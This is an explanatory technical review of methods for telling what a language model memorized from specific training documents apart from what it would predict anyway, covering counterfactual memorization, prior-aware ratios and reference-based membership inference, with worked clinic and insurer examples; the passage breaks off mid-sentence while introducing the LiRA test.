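# Separating what fine-tuning added from what a model would guess anyway in harm evaluations

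## The question, the terms and a worked example

Harm evaluations of language models test whether a model will disclose private information, reproduce copyrighted text or supply dangerous instructions. When a model does one of these things, the evaluator knows that it can, but not why. The model may have stored the material from a particular document in its training data, or it may have produced the same words from general patterns, as it would have without training on that document. To tell these two cases apart, an evaluator needs a counterfactual baseline, which is an estimate of what the evaluation would have found without the training in question. A hospital that wants to share a model built on its records, a publisher that alleges copying and a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release each need a different baseline.

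### Pretraining, fine-tuning and probability

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters using a very large body of general text, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. This data may be texts or answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own answers, and training makes the highly scored ones more likely.

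The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Suppose a diagnosis takes two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.4 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.75. The whole diagnosis then has a probability of 0.3, so if 100 answers were sampled according to the model's probabilities, about 30 would give that diagnosis. The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A passage of 25 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, would be reproduced in full only about 7 times in 100. This is why evaluators have often taken a long word-for-word completion as proof that the text was in the training data.

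### Why an output does not show its source

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested that inference directly in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They pretrained models of several sizes and collected the 50-token sequences that each model completed exactly, meaning that it produced the last 25 tokens when given the first 25 and always choosing the likeliest next token. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed about 150,000 such sequences. For each model, the researchers deleted every exact copy of its sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted sequences word for word. The researchers searched the original data for a few randomly chosen sequences that the new models still completed, and found near-duplicates of each that the deletion had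 missed. A much stricter filter, which removed any passage sharing even five consecutive tokens with a target, cut the share to about 1 per cent, and the remaining sequences tended towards predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment while pretraining a model of 1.5 billion parameters, which completed 74.4 per cent of the test sequences without having seen any of them verbatim. A completion therefore cannot identify the document it came from. Such completions can still be harmful, since a near-copy of a private letter reveals the letter's contents.

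Some text is likely because it is common. After the words "The murder was committed by", a model may continue with "John Doe" because the name is a stock placeholder. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives this example and tests whether a continuation stays likely after many unrelated openings drawn from the training data. On the largest Llama and OPT models examined, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that earlier criteria would have labelled memorized did stay likely, which is consistent with common phrasing. The test takes little compute because it uses a single trained model, but this also limits what it can show. A phrase can be likely after any opening because the model met it thousands of times in training, so the test can rule out a special tie to one passage but can't show whether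 training more broadly made the phrase likely.

Medical data add a complication because clinical models are meant to draw conclusions about patients. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) prompted a model trained on coded hospital records with parts of patients' histories, after removing the codes for the sensitive diagnosis. One history included a very low count of CD8 cells, a kind of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in more than 30 per cent of runs, which the researchers regard as a reasonable inference. Another described a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of runs. Frequency alone does not explain that figure, because fewer than 7 per cent of patients had a substance-abuse diagnosis. The researchers flagged the case for a further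 check.

That check changes the patient's age and tests whether the prediction collapses. In the two cases they illustrate, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the prediction held for people of similar age, which they read as a sign of a general trend. But a memorized record could also affect predictions for patients of nearby ages, and only a model trained without the patient would show whether the prediction came from memorization or a general trend.

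### An invented clinic

In this invented example, a clinic fine-tunes a base model on its patient notes. An evaluator gives the fine-tuned model one patient's name, age and main complaint and asks for the diagnosis 100 times. The model is right 30 times. The evaluator does the same with the base model, which was not trained on the clinic's notes, and it is right 26 times. The clinic then fine-tunes another copy of the base model in the same way, on the same notes except this patient's. That copy is right 29 times.

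The raw rate is 30 per cent, which is 4 points above the base model's rate. The patient's own record added 1 of those points, and the notes on other patients added the other 3. The model could learn from those notes, for instance, which diseases the clinic sees most often.

| Question | Baseline it needs | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| What did this one record cause? | A model fine-tuned in the same way without the record | 1 point |
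| What did the whole fine-tuning set cause? | The base model | 4 points |
| What does the model as a whole make possible? | People without the model, or with other tools and models | Not measured |

The patient's question is the one in the top row. When the answer is averaged over many models trained with and without the text, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) calls it counterfactual memorization. The clinic's management is deciding whether to fine-tune at all, so it would want the 4 points. For the bottom row, the evaluator would have to find out how often someone with a medical textbook, a search engine or a rival model would name the right diagnosis. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually make this last comparison to measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing tools already make possible.

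The chance floor is the score that random guessing or coincidental overlap would reach. If the clinic's notes contained 20 different diagnoses, picking one at random would be right 5 per cent of the time. The prior is what a model would say from general patterns, without having seen the specific text. For this patient, the prior is far above the floor because the age and complaint in the question narrow the possibilities. The prior also depends on which patterns the model could have learned. It is 26 per cent after training on general text alone, and 29 per cent after training on the clinic's other patients as well.

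Detecting differences this small takes far more than 100 tries. Two models with the same true rate of 30 per cent would differ by six points or more in over a third of such comparisons, purely by chance. For a one-point difference to equal two standard errors, the evaluator would need about 17,000 tries per model. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can read the rate directly instead of sampling, but training is also random, so two runs on the same notes will not give identical models. The figures in the example are best read as long-run rates.

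*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real experiment similar to the clinic example. The researchers took published diagnostic cases written by clinicians, attached a made-up patient identifier to each, and fine-tuned models to give the diagnosis from the case and the identifier together. At test time they removed the case and asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone. This leaves a model almost nothing to reason from, so a right answer suggests that it memorized the link between identifier and diagnosis. Because a model can still guess a common diagnosis correctly, the researchers also scored cases it had never trained on and measured how well the scores separated these from the training cases.

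### Teaching and elicitation

Fine-tuning can change a model by teaching it information or a skill it lacked, or by eliciting what it already held. The clinic's base model might hold all the medical knowledge the question requires, yet often reply with a list of symptoms where the evaluator wanted a diagnosis. Fine-tuning on some notes in the right format would fix that and raise the score without adding medical knowledge. But if the patient's own record never left the clinic, the base model cannot have held it, so anything the model learned about this patient from the record itself counts as teaching.

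Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish eliciting a capability from creating one by what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts. The word "practically" is needed because a language model gives almost every text some probability above zero. Their argument also explains why a large gain is weak evidence that training created a capability. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Ideally, such training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the base model gives an answer once in 100 tries, and that answer's reward exceeds that of the alternatives by 4.6 times β, the trained model gives it about half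 the time. A benchmark score could therefore rise from 1 to 50 per cent without training having created any capability on Li and Liu's definition, since anyone could already have obtained the answer by sampling the base model a few hundred times.

A low score before fine-tuning does not show that the model lacked the capability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model may have a capability without displaying it, so the starting score can be the same whether fine-tuning elicits an existing capability or teaches a new one. This matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to elicit an existing capability with little data and computing power, whereas the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and more predictable.

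Donoway and colleagues propose to measure, in bits, how much generalizable information a training run puts into a model. They add up the model's loss on each training answer just before it learns from that answer, then subtract the total loss the finished model would have on the same number of new examples. The paper develops the measure in theory and on toy models, so for evaluators it is more a way to frame the problem than a tested tool.

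### False alarms and false reassurance

Suppose a lawyer for the patient compares the clinic's model with the chance floor of 5 per cent and presents the 25 points of excess as proof that the record leaked. This is a false alarm. Using the base model as the baseline reduces the excess to 4 points, but 3 of those come from other patients' records. The base model is therefore the right baseline for measuring the effect of the whole fine-tuning set, but not the effect of a single record.

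Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that most memorization scores compare the probability a model gives a text with the probability some reference gives it, and that the choice of reference determines what counts as memorization. If the reference is a general-purpose model, a model that has only learned its task well seems to have memorized text, even passages it has never seen.

They also saw the consequences in training. On a set of student essays containing names, addresses and phone numbers, they penalized a model wherever its probabilities were higher than a reference model's. The penalty removed most of the memorization and did little other harm when the reference had trained on the other half of the essays. When the reference was the unmodified base model, the penalty applied to everything the model could learn from the essays. The model got worse at predicting essays, and its memorization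 changed little.

Averages often cause the opposite error, false reassurance. A second invented patient has a rare disease that nothing in the question hints at. The fine-tuned model is right 30 times in 100, while the base model and the model trained without the record are never right. The raw rate is the same as the first patient's, but the record accounts for all of it. In a clinic with 99 patients like the first and one like the second, a record contributes about 1.3 points on average, which looks harmless even though the leak for the second patient is serious.

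Ustaomeroglu and colleagues deliberately created this situation. Of their 2,000 training examples about fictitious job applicants, 20 asked for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit figure that appeared nowhere in the applicant's file. The fine-tuned model memorized the 20 numbers almost perfectly, while its average error on held-out data showed no sign of a problem. The ordinary examples dominated that average and kept it improving for several more passes through the data. Each pass also trained the model again on the 20 numbers, which it could learn only by memorizing them.

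A contaminated baseline has the same effect. If the clinic deletes the patient's record but misses a referral letter that repeats the diagnosis, the comparison model has still been trained on it. Some of that model's 29 correct answers then come from the letter, and the 1-point difference understates what the patient's data contributed. Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates after deleting exact copies, which suggests that such oversights are easy to make in any large collection of text.

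Reassurance can also be false when a correct result is used to answer the wrong question. The 1 point shows that little leaked from the patient's record. It doesn't measure the risk from an employer who types in an applicant's name, age and complaint and gets the right diagnosis 30 times in 100. The employer's guess is equally good whichever training supplied it. Whether the model has created a new danger depends on how well the employer could have guessed without it.

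## Counterfactual memorization measured with 400 models

In the invented clinic, the evaluator measured the effect of one patient's record by fine-tuning a second model without it. Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison for every document in collections of about two million documents each. Training a separate model for each document would have been impractical, so they trained 400 models per collection and used all 400 to measure each document's effect.

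### From labels to documents

Counterfactual memorization extends a definition that Feldman proposed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) for classifiers, models that assign labels to inputs such as photographs. Feldman takes the probability that a classifier gives a training example its recorded label, then subtracts the probability that it does so when trained on everything except that example. Both probabilities are over the random choices made in training. If the difference is above a fixed value, such as 0.5, the label counts as memorized.

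Feldman used the definition to argue that some memorization is unavoidable. Large datasets contain many kinds of examples that appear only once. A training procedure can't distinguish a one-off outlier from the first example of a rare kind that will appear again, so it has to memorize both to do well on the rare kinds.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the label with a whole text, and the probability of a correct label with a general measure of performance:

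mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), where S contains x] − E[M(A(S), x), where S does not contain x]

Here x is one document and S is a random subset of the collection. A is the training procedure, so A(S) is the model that results from training on S. M measures how well that model does on x, and E is the average over many random subsets and training runs. For M, the researchers used accuracy per token, which is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly with its most likely next token when given the true text up to that point. A score of 0.5 means having the document in the training data raised this share by 50 percentage points, for example from 30 to 80 per cent.

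Procedure A can also be fine-tuning. The base model then stays fixed and only the fine-tuning records vary, so the score excludes what the base model had already learned about the text.

Training on random subsets reduces the number of models needed. Feldman's definition removes one example at a time, which requires a fresh set of models for each example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that a dataset of 50,000 examples would need millions of training runs to bring the standard error of each score below 0.1. They instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 image classifiers, each on a random 70 per cent of the data. Each example is in some subsets and not in others, so the same models can be used to score every example, and the number of models needed depends on the desired precision rather than the size of the dataset.

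This score differs slightly from Feldman's original because it measures what an example adds to a random part of the dataset, rather than to all the rest. Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needs much less computation, in which they trained the full network once and retrained only its last layer for each subset. It failed completely to detect memorized examples.

### A toy estimate with eight models

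Suppose eight models each train on a random quarter of a collection that includes a private letter and a templated notice. Zhang and colleagues call the models trained on a document its IN models and the others its OUT models. The accuracies below are invented.

| Model | Trained on the letter? | Accuracy on the letter | Trained on the notice? | Accuracy on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.82 | No | 0.90 |
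| 2 | No | 0.31 | Yes | 0.93 |
| 3 | No | 0.28 | No | 0.91 |
| 4 | No | 0.33 | No | 0.88 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.78 | No | 0.92 |
| 6 | No | 0.30 | Yes | 0.95 |
| 7 | No | 0.27 | No | 0.91 |
| 8 | No | 0.31 | No | 0.88 |

The letter's two IN models average 0.80 and its six OUT models average 0.30, so its score is 0.50. The notice's IN and OUT averages are 0.94 and 0.90, so its score is 0.04. All eight models predict the notice better than the letter, but they would predict it almost as well without training on it.

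Eight models are too few for a reliable score. If model 5 had reached only 0.58 on the letter, the score would have been 0.40. The smallest version uses two models, each trained on a random half of the collection. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show that the difference between two such models is correct on average, but the result from a single pair depends on one random split and two training runs, so adding models makes the estimate more precise.

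### Two million documents, 400 models

The three collections were RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages), and a set of English Wikipedia articles. Zhang and colleagues took the first 2,097,152 documents from each. For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents for 60 passes. Each document therefore had about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models.

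A worst-case formula from Feldman and Zhang allows a typical error of about 0.12 with these numbers. In practice the scores were much steadier, partly because measuring accuracy over a whole document averages out chance variation in single tokens. Document rankings from separate groups of 96 models already agreed closely.

By the end of training, the RealNews models predicted 47.6 per cent of tokens correctly in documents they had trained on and 31.1 per cent in documents they had not. The difference suggests an average score of around 0.16. All but 0.5 per cent of RealNews documents scored above 0.1 at some point in training, but 85 per cent never scored above 0.2.

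An announcement by the American Jewish Congress, printed entirely in capital letters, scored 0.65, near the top. A recipe for pork and noodle soup scored 0.58, and a report about a Texas student whose school had withdrawn his suspension scored 0.28. Two reports on stock options were at the bottom, at 0.04. They shared a template and differed in little more than the company, the date and the prices.

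The highest scores mostly went to texts with an unusual form, such as capitals, tables, lists or a mixture of languages. These scores are a poor guide to how sensitive a text is, because a text with an unusual form, such as a recipe, can be harmless if leaked. Texts with scores in the middle of the range were mostly reports of specific events, which are more relevant to privacy.

Zhang and colleagues measured how easy each document was by adding its IN and OUT accuracies, and found that the easiest and hardest documents both scored low. The easy documents scored low because the OUT models already predicted them well. If the OUT models get 90 per cent of the tokens right, the score cannot exceed 0.1. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, scored low because even the IN models had failed to learn them. Documents in between had the highest scores. It is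 better to report both the IN and OUT averages, because the difference alone does not show why a score is low.

### Tracing a prediction to its source

With the same 400 models, one can also measure how much training on one document helps a model predict a different one, which Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual influence. The calculation is the same except that M measures performance on the second document, so a document's memorization score is its influence on itself.

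Most training documents had almost no influence on any particular unseen article. The exceptions were usually copies or retellings. One test article differed from a training article only in its web address, which began with "http" instead of "https". The influence was 0.38, equal to the training article's own memorization score. Two websites published an Associated Press report about a book by Pope Benedict XVI almost word for word, and the influence of one copy on the other was 0.12. The influence was 0.04 between two differently written reports of a turkey meat recall. Below 0.02, the researchers could see no connection between the documents.

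Influence can therefore identify the document that supplied a piece of information if that one document supplied most of it. When many similar documents supplied it, each gets a small share of the influence. The researchers found this with templated texts, where even very similar pairs had low influence scores.

### When a secret occurs in several documents

Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate in the collection, those with more near-duplicates also tended to have lower memorization scores (correlation −0.39). The OUT models may have trained on a near-duplicate, as with the clinic's overlooked referral letter, and this shrinks the difference that the score measures.

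Zhang and colleagues regard this as an advantage. Earlier methods looked for training text in a model's output and mostly found phrases that occur all over the internet. The new score filters out such phrases without special rules. But it also filters out a phone number that appears in ten documents, even though that number is not common knowledge.

A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a model always learns the number from any document that contains it and never guesses it otherwise. If each model trains on a random quarter of the collection and k other documents contain the number, the chance that an OUT model has seen none of them is 0.75 to the power k, which is also the score for the number. The score is 1 if the number appears in one document, 0.32 if it appears in five, and 0.08 if it appears in ten. Under Feldman's original definition, which removes one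 example from the full dataset, the score is zero if the number appears in two or more documents. But a model trained on the whole collection would know the number in all of these cases.

Repetition also makes leaks more likely. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) cites a finding that models generate a sequence that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. So as the number of copies grows, the counterfactual memorization score can fall while the risk of a leak rises.

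Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 1,000 separate times on questions and answers. Their 1,500 records consisted of 1,000 unique ones and 100 groups of five. Each group contained an original record and four copies, each with one randomly chosen token of the answer replaced. Each record had a 50% chance of being included in a given model's training data. The researchers then calculated the influence of every record on every other. They measured performance by loss, the penalty for giving the true text a low probability, so their scores are on a different scale from those of Zhang and colleagues. To measure extraction, they gave a model the question and compared its answer with the true one using BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording that runs from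 0 to 1.

| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on itself | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of the model's answer with the true one | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates appeared about a third as memorized, but the models' answers came five times as close to the original. The overlap varied widely between records and the copies were artificial, so the exact ratios may not hold for other data, but they are enough to confirm the objection. A high score is good evidence that a document mattered, but a low score does not show that the model's knowledge of its contents is harmless.

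The last row of the table gives the remedy that Meeus and colleagues suggest. When the largest influence on a record is barely larger than the second largest, another record has nearly the same effect, so the evaluator should look for copies. When the researchers applied this test to a standard collection of small photographs, the most suspicious cases were real near-duplicates.

Once the evaluator knows which documents contain the secret, they can include or leave out the whole group together. The score then measures what those documents contributed in total, which is what the secret's owner wants to know. These documents are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues searched for documents with similar wording overall, but that method can miss a phone number shared by two otherwise unrelated letters.

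Some choices of M can also miss the memorization of a secret, even one that occurs only once. If a phone number takes up 10 of a document's 1,000 tokens, learning it perfectly raises the document's accuracy by at most 0.01. The evaluator can avoid this by measuring accuracy on the number alone, but that measurement still depends on the original wording. Satvaty and colleagues point out that a model can reveal the link between a person and a phone number in a sentence it has never seen.

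### A stricter test, against the best performance without the text

In the 400-model experiment, accuracy on unseen documents began to fall after about 5 of the 60 training passes. The researchers compared the IN and OUT models after the last pass, so part of a document's score may reflect the accuracy the OUT models had lost by then, as well as what the IN models had gained from the document.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a measure without this weakness. They compare a German speaker and an English speaker who each learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so less of the recital depends on memory. To find out how much a model could have guessed, they train it without the text and record the lowest loss it reaches on that text after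 any number of passes. They count a text as memorized only when a model that does train on it gets below that level. They call this contextual memorization, and its score is:

(lowest loss without the text − loss with the text) ÷ lowest loss without the text

Suppose a model trained without a text reaches its lowest loss on that text, 1.2, after 5 passes through the training data. By pass 20, the model has started to memorize other texts, and its loss on this one has risen to 2.0. A model trained with the text has a loss of 0.6 at pass 20. The contextual score is (1.2 − 0.6) ÷ 1.2, or 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues' version of counterfactual memorization uses the loss at pass 20 for both models, which gives (2.0 − 0.6) ÷ 2.0, or 0.7. If the model trained with the text had a loss of 1.5 instead, their version would still give 0.25, but there would be no memorization by the contextual measure, because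 1.5 is above 1.2.

The contextual score can never be the higher of the two, because the lowest loss over all passes cannot exceed the loss at any one of them. This makes it a good choice for ruling out general learning as the explanation for a result, but it is less suited to measuring privacy. As soon as a model's loss on a text is lower than it would have been without training on that text, an attacker can use the difference in a membership inference test, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that this can happen before contextual memorization begins. The measure doesn't solve the problem of repeated secrets either, because a model trained without one document can still reach a low loss on a phone number that appears in others.

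It also needs at least as much retraining, plus a record of the loss after each pass. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by substituting an unseen string for the one they would otherwise have to remove from the training data. They worked mainly with artificial languages, made up of strings of digits or letters that follow a known grammar, where they could count how often each string occurs. The substitution works there because equally frequent strings were about equally hard to learn. In ordinary language, two equally common texts can differ greatly in difficulty, which the researchers list as a limitation of the method.

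For real text, Ghosh and colleagues tried another substitute, a model that others had trained on different data. They took 10,000 strings that an earlier study had classed as memorized by Pythia, a model with about a billion parameters, and gave them to OLMo, a model of similar size. OLMo did at least as well as Pythia on 38.5 per cent of them, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that these strings are predictable from context.

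That is convincing for their examples of repeated phrases and numbered lists. It is less convincing for a passage from the Acts of the Apostles, which both models completed perfectly. OLMo was trained on a different collection of texts, but that collection may well have included the Bible too.

### A cheaper test that uses a single model

Tiwari and colleagues need no retraining, because they test whether a continuation stays likely after unrelated openings. For an opening p and a continuation s, their measure of prior-aware memorization is:

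ratio = P(s | p) ÷ P(s), where P(s) ≈ [P(s | q₁) + P(s | q₂) + … + P(s | q_c)] ÷ c

Here P(s | p) is the probability that the model continues p with s. Each q is an opening drawn at random from the training data, and c is the number of openings, which was 5,000 in the main experiments. A text counts as memorized if it passes two tests. First, P(s | p) must be high enough for extraction to be a practical risk, which the researchers set at 1 in 100 for four-token names and 1 in 10,000 for 50-token passages. Second, the ratio must exceed the average ratio for stock sentences such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", which the researchers calculated separately for each model.

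One test of whether the ratio agrees with counterfactual memorization compared a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia articles with 50 others, each trained without one chosen sequence. Each sequence consisted of an opening and a name that continued it. The names ranged from "United States of America", which occurred about 500 times, to names that occurred once. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, which is enough to rank texts roughly but leaves about half of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other. The test took 50 extra training runs for each random starting point, so a method without retraining is attractive.

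The 55 to 90 per cent of sequences that looked like common phrasing on the largest models are those that passed the first test and failed the second. The highest figures are for the short names, many of which belong to politicians, celebrities and countries. The researchers also tested 1,000 passages from a public extraction contest, each occurring exactly once in the training data. About 40 per cent of the passages that looked memorized also failed the second test, which is possible because a text that is unique as a whole can still end the way many others do.

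These percentages depend on what the ratio can detect. A model that has never seen a particular list of numbers will still continue "1, 2, 3, 4" with "5, 6, 7, 8", but it will rarely produce those numbers after a random opening. The ratio is therefore high even though the model has only followed a pattern. Comparison with a model trained without the list would show this. The stock sentences used to set the threshold have a similar problem, since "if you have any questions" is far likelier after "Please let me know" than after most other words. A sequence can therefore fall below the threshold and still be much likelier after its own opening than elsewhere. For the short names, however, the number of sequences classed as memorized stayed about the same until the researchers had cut the threshold by more than half.

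The ratio handles repeated strings better than the counterfactual score does. If a phone number appears in 10 of two million documents, a random opening will almost never come from one of them, so P(s) stays tiny and the ratio stays high. The ratio would fall only if the number were repeated very often relative to the size of the collection.

The method still requires access to the model's probabilities and a sample of its training data. Tiwari and colleagues applied it at scale only to base models. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the kind of text a model was trained on, so openings drawn from the original web pages may give the wrong value for P(s). The researchers leave adapting the method to these models for later work.

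## The pretrained model as a reference for its fine-tuned version

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models to measure how much each document had changed a model's behaviour. Often an evaluator only needs to know whether a particular text was in the training data. Membership inference tests this using the model's behaviour. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that reliably identifying even a few people in a sensitive medical dataset is itself a privacy violation. For example, if the dataset covers only patients with HIV, membership reveals the diagnosis.

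Many organisations fine-tune a base model that anyone can download, so the evaluator can often use the base model for comparison. Running both models on the same text shows what the fine-tuning changed.

### Scoring a text under both models

The test has three steps. The evaluator first gives the text to the fine-tuned model and records its loss, which is the negative logarithm of each token's probability, averaged over the text. The evaluator then does the same with the base model and subtracts:

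gain(x) = loss of the base model on x − loss of the fine-tuned model on x

Finally, the evaluator chooses a threshold and classifies every text with a larger gain as part of the fine-tuning set. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, so the gain also measures how many times more likely the text has become. Some versions of the test divide the two average losses instead.

Comparing the fine-tuned model's loss with the base model's corrects for how hard a text is to predict. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a base model on letters to its customers (all figures for the insurer are invented). A two-line thank-you note that is not in the fine-tuning set has a loss of 1.1 under the fine-tuned model, or a typical probability of 33 per cent per token. A letter that is in the set, about a burst aquarium and a ruined harpsichord, has a loss of 2.6, or about 7 per cent per token.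 Any threshold on the raw loss that classifies the letter as part of the set also includes the note, because the note is easier to predict. The base model's losses are 1.2 for the note and 3.4 for the letter. Subtracting the fine-tuned losses from these gives gains of 0.1 and 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 on the gain classifies both texts correctly.

Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on half of a dataset of small photographs, then tested whether its raw loss on a photograph showed which half the photograph came from. The test was right 60 per cent of the time. All of the 1 per cent of photographs with the highest losses came from the half not used for training, so a very high loss was good evidence that the model had not trained on a photograph. But among the 1 per cent with the lowest losses, where training photographs should be most common, only 48 per cent came from the training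 half. A very low loss was therefore no evidence that the model had trained on a photograph.

### Two measures of success

Researchers call texts in the training data members and all others non-members. The most common measure of a test is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

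The other measure is the true positive rate, the share of members that the test identifies, at a fixed false positive rate. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an evaluator who accepts a false positive rate of 1 per cent sets the threshold so that only 10 non-members pass, then counts the members that pass. If 146 do, the true positive rate is 14.6 per cent.

Carlini and colleagues prefer this second measure because a serious leak can occur even when the AUC is low. In their hypothetical example, a test identifies one member in 1,000 with certainty and guesses about all the others. Its AUC is barely above 0.5, yet the people it identifies have lost their privacy. By contrast, the raw-loss test on photographs did better than guessing overall but found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

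### What the base model adds

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) compared tests with and without a reference model in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 texts and tried to distinguish these from 10,000 held-out texts from the same source. On six datasets of synthetic text, such as lessons, stories and how-to articles, the methods without a reference reached an AUC of about 0.6. The best earlier method, which uses the ratio of the average losses of the fine-tuned and base models, averaged 0.754. The researchers' own method, which also uses both models, averaged 0.826.

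Their method differs in how it combines the tokens. It slides windows of 2 to 40 tokens along the text and checks whether the fine-tuned model's total loss in each window is lower than the base model's. The score is the share of windows where the fine-tuned model's loss is lower, averaged over ten window sizes. The size of the difference within a window does not affect the score.

An invented example with ten-token texts shows why this helps. In a non-member, the fifth token is a technical term that is common in the fine-tuning set. Its loss falls by 8.0 and the loss of each other token rises by 0.1, so the average gain is 0.71. In a member, the loss of every token falls by 0.3, so the average gain is 0.3 and the non-member wrongly scores higher. Each text has eight windows of three tokens. All eight show a gain in the member, but only the three that include the technical term do in the non-member.

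The method's advantage is larger at low false positive rates. On synthetic lessons in the style of the educational website Khan Academy, it found 14.6 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for the ratio of average losses. Its performance depends heavily on the length of the text and the size of the model. The AUC rose from 0.606 with the first 64 tokens of each lesson to 0.833 with 512. The test barely distinguished members from non-members for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but for GPT-J, with 6 billion, the AUC was 0.961 and the test found 56.6 per cent of members at the 1 per cent rate.

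Savine (2024) applied the likelihood ratio to medical text in *AI Safety*, a study of memorization in fine-tuned models. Savine fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 3,000 short passages about drug side effects. The test divides the base model's probability for a passage by the fine-tuned model's and classifies the passage as a member of the fine-tuning data if the ratio is below a threshold. The AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.83, depending on which of the model's matrices training could adjust, and how freely. For a real attack, Savine would set the threshold so that the test wrongly classifies at most 10 per cent of held-out passages as members.

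These passages came from published case reports and biomedical literature, so some of them may have been in Llama 2's pretraining data. That would contaminate the baseline and make the test less sensitive. This kind of test requires that the private texts were not in the pretraining data, an assumption that Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. The assumption is reasonable for hospital records but less so for text that has been on the web.

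Lu and colleagues also show that tests without a reference model can reach AUCs well above 0.6. On a dataset of medical conversations, two earlier tests of this type reached 0.837 and 0.847, and their own reached 0.942. Their test places related text before a passage and measures how much the model's prediction of the passage improves. The improvement is small for passages in the fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning has already produced most of the possible improvement. How much a reference model helps therefore depends on the dataset and the fine-tuning.

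### When house style looks like a trained record

As in the clinic example, the gain over the base model includes what the model learned from all the other records, such as their shared vocabulary and stock phrases. In Chen and colleagues' measurements on the Khan Academy lessons, fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 per token on members and 0.331 on non-members. Texts that the model had never trained on therefore showed about five-sixths of the gain that members did, and membership inference can use only the remaining sixth.

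Suppose the insurer closes every letter with the same paragraph: "The Hearthside Promise covers your claim, and your Promise Partner will ring within two working days." After fine-tuning, the insurer sends a new customer a letter that contains little else. The base model's loss on this letter is 3.0 because the wording is unusual. The fine-tuned model's loss is 0.6 because its training data contained the paragraph thousands of times. The gain of 2.4 is three times that of the aquarium letter, so the test flags the new letter even though it was written after training. Raising the threshold would not help, because it would exclude the aquarium letter first. Sliding windows would not help either, because the gain extends over the whole paragraph.

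Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. The tokens with the largest gains were about as common in non-members as in members, because a token gains that much only if it occurs throughout the fine-tuning set. Members and non-members differed most clearly in the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did. Their explanation is that fine-tuning raises the probability of the domain's common phrases at the expense of other words, and that this loss is smaller in texts the model trains on.

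A less similar reference gives worse results. Replacing the correct base model with a Pythia model half its size lowered the method's AUC on the lessons from 0.837 to 0.774. Replacing it with GPT-J, which has a different architecture, lowered the AUC to 0.673. To remove the effect of house style, an evaluator needs a reference closer to the fine-tuned model than the base model is.

### Matched reference models

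The closest reference is another copy of the base model, fine-tuned in the same way on the same kind of data but without the text in question. Such a copy has also learned the Hearthside paragraph. Carlini and colleagues' Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) uses many such models, along with others that did train on the text, like the OUT and IN models in the 400-model experiment. Zhang and colleagues compared the averages of the two groups, whereas LiRA tests which group a particular model resembles.

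To apply LiRA to one text, the evaluator records the score that each IN model and each OUT model gives it, and fits a bell curve to each group. The evaluator then takes the score from the model under test and calculates:

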